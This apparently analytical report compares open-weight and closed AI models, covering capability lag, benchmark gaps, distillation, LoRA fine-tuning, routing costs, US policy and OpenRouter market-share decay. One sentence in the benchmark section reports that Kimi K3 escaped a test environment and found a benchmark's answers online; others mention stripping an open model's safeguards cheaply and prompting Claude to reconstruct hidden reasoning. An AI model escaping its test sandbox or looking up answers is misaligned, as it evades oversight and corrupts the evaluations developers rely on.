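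The usual way to measure an open model's lag is to find the first closed model that reached its score and count the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a version of the Artificial Analysis scores designed for comparisons over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind and was still the best American open-weight model.

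Each figure holds only for one date, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Customers could pay to use K3.1 Pro from 23 October, only 52 days after a closed model reached its level. Raschka adds that labs may have had private models that reached these scores earlier.

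An average over time is less sensitive to such details. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months in its May 2026 update, which covered models since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it moves in cycles, in which a frontier lab pulls ahead with an advance, then other labs work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that the time open models took to match the first closed model halved from each era to the next. This pattern rests on only three observations and depends on where they drew the lines between eras.

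Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If these trends continue, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the date seriously, since the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind on Raschka's measure.

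### Why the gap is often wider in practice

Benchmark scores can overstate a follower's ability. Labs can train for the kinds of question that well-known tests contain, and they can choose favourable settings. Moonshot ran all of K3's published benchmarks at maximum effort, which uses far more tokens than most customers would pay for. A model may also be able to find the answers. In August K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin.

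Private tests are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The results Amazon (2026) published when it launched Ergo show an even sharper contrast. The table compares scores on two named benchmarks with scores on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it kept out of Ergo's training data.

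| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 6.3 | 55.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 60.1 | 9.0 | 40.8 |

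K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on DeepSWE but loses to it by almost 27 on Amazon's held-out tasks. DeepSWE no longer seems to distinguish between strong models, because GPT-5.5 comes within about 2 points of Opus 5.5 there but is 30 points behind on the held-out tasks. Judged by DeepSWE alone, open models would appear to have already won. Amazon chose the held-out tasks, and other companies' work may differ from its own, but Amazon's own model also does much worse on them than the closed models. K3.1 Pro still scored higher on them than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released exactly six months before K3.1 Pro went on sale. The practical gap is therefore larger than 64 days but probably not much more than half a year.

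Models tend to show weaknesses on long tasks that don't appear on short ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that on narrow hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack it only matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

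K3 fared similarly. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for front-end code, which determines what users see on a website. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

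The lag depends on the skill as well as the length of the task. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a set of hacking tests in October 2026 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. On a broad set of government tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

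For a customer with short, routine work, a six-month lag may not matter. Mozilla's report suggests that either kind of model can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. That somewhat overstates the models' ability, since the underlying measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They write many prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as fixing faulty code, and send them to the teacher. They usually discard the bad answers. Then they adjust the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answers, token by token, when given the same prompts. Finally, they test the student and write more prompts for whatever it still does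 badly.

Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

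No court or regulator has ruled on the accusation, and Anthropic has described its evidence but not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. If its numbers are right, the copying was cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 output tokens, 16 million exchanges would have cost about $800,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, plus a charge for input. Long coding sessions would have cost more, but hardly enough to deter a company that trains large models.

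Copying answers works best when the task is short. Suppose that a student departs from its teacher's path with probability ε at each step. The probability of at least one departure in T steps is

**P = 1 − (1 − ε)^T**

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this gives about 63%, so a student that copies 99% of individual steps correctly strays on most 100-step tasks. To lower the probability to 10%, it would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.1% per step.

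The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally risky, but real mistakes cluster in difficult tasks. If half of all tasks carried no risk and the other half carried a risk of 2% per step, the average would still be 1%, but the student would stray on only 43% of tasks. A student that strays may still succeed, because there may be several good ways to do a task and the student may correct its mistake. Recovery is difficult, though, for a student trained only on its teacher's successful attempts and never on recovering from mistakes.

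Closed labs make copying harder by hiding most of their models' reasoning. A rival can see the answer but not the discarded attempts that came before it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reconstructed reasoning may be good training material, but it may differ from how Claude reached the answer.

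Reinforcement learning provides the missing practice, because the student model makes its own mistakes and learns which corrections work. It requires tasks, a way to score attempts, and a lot of computing. A teacher model can help with the tasks and the scoring, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. But the student's attempts still have to run on its developer's own chips.

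This may be why people who have studied K3 closely doubt that distillation explains most of its quality. According to Interconnects, it contributed relatively little. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably Fable 5 above all, but that this explains far from all of K3's quality. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when K3 came out, which left time for some late post-training but not much else.

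Some people take K3's weakness at hacking as a sign of distillation, since a student model can't copy answers that Claude refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises this possibility. If distillation was the cause, the weakness didn't last long. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in July and K3.1 Pro solved 81% in October, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. Better defences against distillation would probably slow followers down, but would not stop them.

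### Whether free weights will keep coming

The argument so far assumes that somebody will keep giving away models that are expensive to make. According to Interconnects, the Chinese labs originally did so because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers in the San Francisco area, and could not easily get them with closed models. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, adds in a comment reprinted by Mowshowitz that few people would pay for a Chinese model behind the frontier, and that China lacks the chips to serve many customers itself. He also thinks that some of the labs believe in openness.

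Most of these reasons get weaker as the models get better. Alibaba used to keep its largest models closed and announced an open one only in July 2026, days after K3 appeared. Mowshowitz guesses that its closed models weren't good enough to sell. A lab whose models are good enough may keep them closed, particularly once it has shareholders to answer to, and Moonshot has told investors that it plans to go public. Moonshot could still release weights, but later. It sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before anyone could download the model, and it could extend that period to six months.

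Governments could also intervene. Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI the week of K3's release, but Mowshowitz expects Beijing to reverse course abruptly if it comes to see the models as dangerous. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training suggests that the labs have thought about this too. US officials have considered making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in summer 2026 and decided against it.

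American companies have different motives. Amazon says that customers asked for models they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. Amazon also sells computing, and Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Ergo is available through Amazon's cloud and that its fastest version runs on Amazon's own chips. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron family of open models, presumably has a similar motive, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips. Neither company has to earn back the cost of a model by selling access to it.

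OpenAI and Google sell access to their models, and they have been careful about what they give away. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scores 141 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has only 31 billion parameters and comes with restrictions on its use. Both companies probably want to keep developers from settling on a competitor's open model without giving them a reason to stop paying for the best closed one. Either company could end these releases without losing much.

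Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so ending new open-weight releases would not return existing capabilities to their earlier prices. It would give the frontier labs more time to profit from new capabilities, though. If Chinese labs had withheld their latest models and Amazon had kept releasing its own, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026 would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

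## Fine-tuning and routing as substitutes for frontier models

A company that downloads an open-weight model can train it further for its own work. The add-on that Sernau saw hobbyists train for about $100 in 2023 was an early example. Companies such as Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding software Cursor, now do this on a much larger scale. A company can also use a frontier model only for the requests that need it. Either way, the company pays the frontier labs less, and on some kinds of work it gives up little quality.

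### How a company adapts a model

In supervised fine-tuning, a company collects requests paired with good answers, such as customer complaints and its best staff's replies, and trains the model to give similar answers. The company can also use reinforcement learning, where it supplies tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. Reinforcement learning suits work whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests.

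Either method can adjust every weight in the model, which engineers call full fine-tuning. This takes a lot of memory because the training software must store several extra numbers for each weight it changes. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

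**W′ = W + (α / r) × BA**

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The company chooses the rank r, usually a small number, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. Full fine-tuning would change d × k numbers, while LoRA trains only r(d + k). With d = k = 8,192 and r = 16:

- full fine-tuning: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers
- LoRA: 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers

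LoRA therefore trains about 0.4% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. But it can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions, so it can't make every change that full fine-tuning can.

LoRA saves much less computing than a reader might expect from the 0.4% figure. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, puts LoRA's computing at about 67% of full fine-tuning, since every example still has to pass through the whole model. The larger benefit is commercial, because one server can hold one copy of the original model and many customers' adapters (their pairs of A and B). A hosting company can therefore spread the cost of its chips over all those customers.

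### When a small correction is enough

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama and Qwen models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. LoRA learned just as well on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the examples held more information than the adapter could store. Baseten (2025), a model-hosting company, found a similar limit on a clinical note-taking task. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 started to lag. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), gains from raising the rank levelled off at about 64 with 5,000 examples, although rank 16 was only slightly worse.

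Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity, because each attempt teaches the model little more than whether it succeeded. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit of information, the total is about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites other experiments with the same result.

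LoRA did much worse in a test of multi-step procedures. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models on conversations that Claude wrote by following flowcharts for booking a trip, troubleshooting Zoom and handling an insurance claim. Claude then played the customer and scored each model from 1 to 5 on how well it carried out the procedure.

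| Procedure | Steps in flowchart | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The LoRA models finished at least 95% of the travel conversations, but they often skipped decisions or failed to collect information along the way. Judging them by completion rate alone would therefore overstate how well they worked.

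The two sets of results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines Lab measured how well a model predicted the text of the examples. Dennis and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA did this better than fully fine-tuned models but followed the procedure less well. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave very different patterns in a model's weights.

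But Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for LoRA, whereas Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best one in every experiment. Dennis and colleagues argue that a different rate would not have helped, because training had already run its course. Still, the travel scores oddly got worse as the adapter got bigger, and poor settings could be the reason.

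A company with a complicated procedure may find it most practical to fine-tune all the parameters of a small model. Dennis and colleagues did this for a 3-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card, and for an 8-billion-parameter model on eight data-centre chips. Doing the same for a trillion-parameter model would be far more expensive.

### How tuned models compare with frontier models

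In companion work, Dennis and colleagues report that a small, fully fine-tuned model came close to frontier quality on procedures of this kind. It cost about a hundredth as much as agents that rely on separate software to direct each step.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on the Artificial Analysis index for coding agents and second on cost per task. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

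Cursor has advantages that most companies lack. According to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*, it trained the previous version, Composer 2, only on code. A program can test code automatically. The company was also valuable enough for SpaceX to buy it for $60 billion.

Narrow training can make a model worse at other tasks. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two small models trained to use software tools without reading the tools' descriptions. On general multiple-choice questions, one kept about 80% of its original score and the other only 61%. This hardly matters if the model does only one job, but a company with mixed requests needs a way to send those outside the model's specialty to another model.

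### How routing divides the work

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model judged able to handle it. Some routers choose a model before either one has answered. Others let the cheap model try first and call the expensive one if the answer isn't good enough. In that case the average cost of a request is

**cost per request = c + v + p × C**

where c is the cost of the cheap attempt, v the cost of checking it, p the share of requests that go on to the expensive model and C what that model costs. With c = 10 cents, v = 5 cents, C = $1 and p = 30%, a request costs 45 cents on average, less than half of what the expensive model charges. The saving disappears if the cheap model has to pass on 85% of its requests. It also disappears if only a well-paid person can do the checking.

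Harvey, a startup that sells AI to lawyers, trained the cheap model GLM-5.2 itself and lets it call Claude Fable 5 for tasks it classifies as hard, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), which reprints a Next Web article based largely on Wall Street Journal reporting. A model that gets a legal question wrong may also misclassify its difficulty. The article gives no figures for Harvey's savings or error rate.

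Cursor tried a different division of labour, in which a frontier model plans and cheaper models carry out the plan. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how groups of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet or to SQLite's code. Some press reports say that Cursor was building a web browser, but that was an earlier experiment. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each combination of models:

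| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Cursor informally graded the runs that used only Opus or only Fable. The other four combinations later passed every test in a suite with millions of database queries.

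The cheapest run cost $1,339 and the GPT-5.5 run cost $10,565. People usually quote this eightfold difference, but most of it came from using fewer tokens rather than cheaper ones. The cheapest run used 2.6 billion tokens at an average of 52 cents per million, while the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion at 72 cents. Comparing the cheapest run with Opus working alone is fairer and puts the saving at 74%. Grok 4.5 came close to the lowest cost without any division of labour.

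A stronger planner did not lower the total cost. Fable 5 spent slightly less on planning than Opus, but its workers used several times as many tokens. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that Cursor was testing its own product on one task, and that few real projects have such thorough tests. SQLite's code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training.

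In the cheapest run, the Composer workers cost $411, which leaves about $930 for Opus. Anthropic would earn 82% less from this split than if Opus had done the whole job. But if the customer would otherwise have used GPT-5.5, Anthropic would gain about $930 and OpenAI would lose more than $10,000. Opus accounted for about two-thirds of the run's cost but only a small fraction of its tokens, so a lab's share of tokens can fall much further than its share of spending.

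### What the frontier lab loses

Suppose a customer spends S on a frontier lab and moves a share s of that spending to a model that costs a tenth as much for the same work. The lab keeps (1 − s)S, the cheap model's supplier receives 0.1sS, and the customer saves 0.9sS. For a customer who used to spend $1 million a year:

| Share moved | Frontier lab keeps | Cheap supplier receives | Customer saves |
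|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $700,000 | $30,000 | $270,000 |
| 70% | $300,000 | $70,000 | $630,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 | $810,000 |

The customer saves nine-tenths of the revenue the lab loses, and the lab's final loss depends heavily on how the customer uses those savings. If a customer that moved 70% of its usage to the cheaper model keeps its budget at $1 million and buys more of both models in the same proportion, the lab's revenue from that customer falls by 19%, to about $810,000, instead of by 70%.

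Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in June 2026 that the cryptocurrency exchange had halved its AI spending by steering staff towards Kimi and GLM models, ChinaTechNews reports. If those models cost a tenth as much for the same work, Coinbase would have had to move about 56% of its original spending to them to halve the bill.

Profit falls by less than revenue if the lab can cut its costs. At a serving margin of 60%, a lab that loses $700,000 in revenue avoids $280,000 in serving costs, so its profit falls by $420,000. If the lab has already committed to pay for the chips and can't find other customers for them, its profit falls by the full $700,000.

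A lab can also offer the cheap model itself. If the customer in the example moved 70% of its spending to the lab's own small model, the lab would keep $370,000 instead of $300,000. This recovers little of the revenue but keeps the customer. An Anthropic executive told the Journal that customers can choose between intelligence and price within the company's own range.

Customers keep using the frontier model for the requests where quality matters most to them, so the lab may be able to keep its price high for those requests. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, used to run 1,000 agents on an Anthropic model through subscriptions. When Anthropic stopped allowing this, paying by the token would have cost "like 100 grand per day", according to Telnyx's chief executive. The company now runs 1,400 agents on Zhipu AI's models, but Fable 5 still plans their work and OpenAI's GPT-5.6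 Sol reviews it. The subscriptions had cost Telnyx much less than paying by the token, so Anthropic lost far less than $100,000 a day when Telnyx switched.

### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what three of them told investigators:

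- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2 on a Moonshot AI model, which became public only after an independent developer identified it.

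Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Their use of these models therefore doesn't appear in any Chinese lab's sales, and it is hard to tell how much revenue American labs have lost. DoorDash's threshold implies that it spent at least $125,000 in total, a small sum for a company of its size, although the true figure could be much higher.

How much American labs lose on Airbnb's phone call summaries depends on what Airbnb would have bought instead. Suppose each summary takes 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At 250,000 summaries a day, that would cost about $4.1 million a year at Fable 5's prices and about $41,000 at GPT-6 Luna's. Hardly anyone would use Fable 5 to summarise phone calls, so the loss is probably much closer to the lower figure.

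The report makes 12 recommendations (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. None of this is law, but the government had already taken a narrower step in October, when the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

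The proposed restrictions would probably have little effect on the price of routine work, because a contractor that gave up DeepSeek could use GPT-6 Luna, which costs less. The effect would be larger for difficult work, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Contractors limited to American models would have to wait longer for a free alternative, and the labs could charge them more in the meantime. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who warn that such pressure would raise costs for American companies. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they may be right about difficult work.

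The restrictions could also affect customers they don't cover. A company with some federal contracts might drop Chinese models rather than maintain two systems. A bill of materials would also let private buyers see when a product uses a Chinese model, and an analyst at the research firm Gartner has warned that naming such a model can lead to suspicion and resistance from procurement departments.

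The chairmen's plan for American open-weight models would instead push prices down. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill from September with a similar aim. If such efforts succeed, OpenAI and Anthropic could have fewer Chinese competitors but face new American ones with government support.

### Where the savings disappear

The computing needed to adapt a model can be cheap. The House report says a few thousand dollars' worth is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu AI's newest open-weight model. The people who collect examples, run the training and check the results usually cost more, and they need experience. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, part of the manual for its hosted training service, warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which needs a rate about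 ten times as high.

Labs can make many fine-tuning projects pointless by cutting prices, at some cost to their own revenue. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a team that moves work from a lab's model to a tuned model that costs 10% as much. The company breaks even once it moves work that would have cost about $1.1 million a year at the lab. If the lab then cuts its price by 80%, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna in July, work that used to cost a dollar costs 20 cents from the lab and 10 cents with the tuned model. The company would then have to move work that used to cost $10 million a year to break even.

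Companies also need a good way to test the results. Without one, they can't tell whether fine-tuning has worked or which requests a router can safely send to the cheap model. Cursor could check its database against millions of known answers, but a law firm has no comparable test for a contract, and a mistake it discovers later may cost far more than it saved on tokens.

An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so when a better base model appears, the company has to train and test a new adapter or stay with the old model. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Later base models may also come with more conditions. According to the House report, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Hosting can also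 be an obstacle. In late July 2026, the main model services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not yet support Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

A new general model can also outperform a tuned one. A company that spent a year training an open model to match the previous year's best models could have waited and bought GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI says is about as good as those models and far cheaper. The company would still have its training examples and tests, which it could use to tune a newer model or to check whether Luna is good enough.

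## How quickly customers leave a model

On the OpenRouter marketplace, a frontier model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by about 96% in a year. Most of the lost share goes to newer models from other companies. This is the best available measurement of how loyal customers are to a model, but labs don't necessarily lose customers at the same rate. A customer who drops one Claude model may move to the next one, and OpenRouter covers only a small part of what the labs sell.

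### Measuring a product that doesn't wear out

The estimates come from the same study in which Zhang and colleagues measured how fast prices fall. A model's weights do not degrade, so a 2024 model answers a question today just as it did at release. If its share of customer spending shrinks, the likely reason is that the alternatives have improved.

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the weekly history from 437 copies of its pages in the Internet Archive, and used OpenRouter's own data feed for the last 22 weeks. This gave them 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. For each version in each week they calculated

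**revenue = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens**

and divided the result by the revenue of all paid versions. The outcome is the version's revenue share. Revenue is very concentrated, with ten versions taking 88% of it in a typical week.

The study also needed a measure of capability that was comparable between 2024 and 2026. Artificial Analysis has revised its index too often to provide one, so the study applied an item-response model to scores on individual tests. This method comes from educational testing, where it can place students on one scale even if they sat different exams, as long as the exams overlap. The unit of capability is one standard deviation across the models on sale, and the best available model improved by about one unit a year.

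### Why a version's share shrinks

Zhang and colleagues assume that each developer picks the model that suits it best, given capability, price and some personal preference. A version's share of tokens is then its own appeal divided by the appeal of everything on offer:

**sᵢ = Aᵢ / (A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₙ), where Aᵢ = e^(θkᵢ) × pᵢ^(−λ)**

Here sᵢ is the share of version i, kᵢ is its capability and pᵢ is its price. A₀ stands for free versions and small models that the study doesn't track individually. Customers' sensitivity to capability is θ, and their sensitivity to price is λ. The full estimate also accounts for speed, context window and the developer's reputation.

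The main estimate of θ is 2.74. If two versions differ only in that one is a full unit more capable, the more capable one gets about 15 (e^2.74) times as many tokens. The corresponding estimate of λ is 0.69, so halving the price multiplies a version's share by only about 1.6. The price estimate is much less certain, as the study's wide range of price elasticities showed.

Nothing in a version's own appeal changes after release if its price stays the same. Its share falls because the denominator grows. If rivals' capability rises by g units a year, the share falls at a rate of

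**θ × (1 − sᵢ) × g**

The formula includes the factor (1 − sᵢ) because a version loses tokens only to other models. The average frontier version has a share of about 1.6% in its first year, so the formula gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78. This is a continuous rate, so the share left after a year is e^(−2.78), about 6%.

The same formula can be applied to a whole lab that stops releasing models. A lab with 27% of the market would lose about 87% of its share in a year. If every closed lab stopped at once and open-weight models kept improving at the usual pace, each closed lab would still lose about 41% of its share. These figures are calculated from the formula rather than observed, since no leading lab has stopped releasing models.

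### How fast it happens and who gains

The measured decline is close to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues define a frontier version as one whose capability ranks in the top tenth of models on sale when it launches. They measure its decline from four weeks after launch, to give developers time to adopt it. The median frontier version loses half of its revenue share in twelve weeks and three-quarters in twenty. After a year, about 4% of that share remains. Less capable versions last only slightly longer, with a half-life of thirteen weeks.

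Individual models lost share in different ways. GPT-4o reached 18% of revenue on OpenRouter, then declined in steps as rivals released new models, and was below 1% a year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released a replacement, the older model had a quarter of its former share, although Anthropic never changed the older model's price.

To work out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed as a baseline, and assumed that their appeal was constant. On that assumption, a fall in their combined share means that the alternatives became more attractive, and the token counts show which alternatives grew. Of the share lost by the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, 84% went to newer versions from other developers and 14% to newer versions from the same developer.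 Almost none of the loss was due to price cuts on older models.

Customers mostly stayed on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues examined 277 applications that buy through it and found that model versions lost share inside each application as its developer moved to newer models. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. A new frontier version typically entered an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving on OpenRouter. Developers took about five and a half weeks to complete half of the eventual shift, because they had to check the new model on their own work before using it for everything.

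### Programming, role-play and translation

How quickly customers leave a model depends heavily on what they use it for. The table gives the half-life of a frontier version's share of the tokens in each selected use.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life | Sensitivity to capability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks | 1.7 |
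| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 1.5 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decay | 1.8 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.6 |

Programming customers are the most demanding and leave a model fastest, as the formula predicts. A coding agent that makes a mistake early in a long task may waste all the work that follows, so even a modest improvement is valuable. Across twelve uses, measured decay averages 0.96 times the prediction. When Zhang and colleagues estimated θ from data up to May 2025 and tested it on versions released later, the ratio was 1.03, though the margin of error ran from 0.63 to 1.38.

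For translation, the formula predicts a loss of about 3% a week, but versions held their share for a year, partly because customers were still adopting a model long after its launch, which offset the losses. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens. Role-play customers also adopt models slowly, and the versions they used lasted longer than predicted.

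The overall figure of twelve weeks therefore mostly describes programmers. A lab whose customers translate documents or answer health questions would see much slower turnover. But customers also spend heavily on coding, so slower turnover in other uses offers Anthropic and OpenAI little reassurance.

### How well the results hold up

The speed of the decline is the most secure finding. The half-life stays between 10 and 14 weeks when Zhang and colleagues define the frontier more broadly or narrowly, or change how long they must observe a version before including it. Adjusting for speed, delays, price and the number of hosts reduces the weekly decline only slightly, which suggests that slower service explains little of the loss of customers from old versions. Replacing the study's capability scale with Epoch AI's index changes the predicted rate by about 3%.

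The share of the loss that goes to rivals is less certain. It stays between 76% and 90% if the fixed point of comparison is versions at least 12 to 45 weeks old, but drops to 53% if they must be a year old. It also falls to 68% under another definition of a frontier version. A further check allows for customers who prefer to stay with the same developer. It attributes 79% of the loss to rivals and 36% to the developer's own newer versions. (These add up to more than 100% because the calculation also finds that the old version gained some appeal.)

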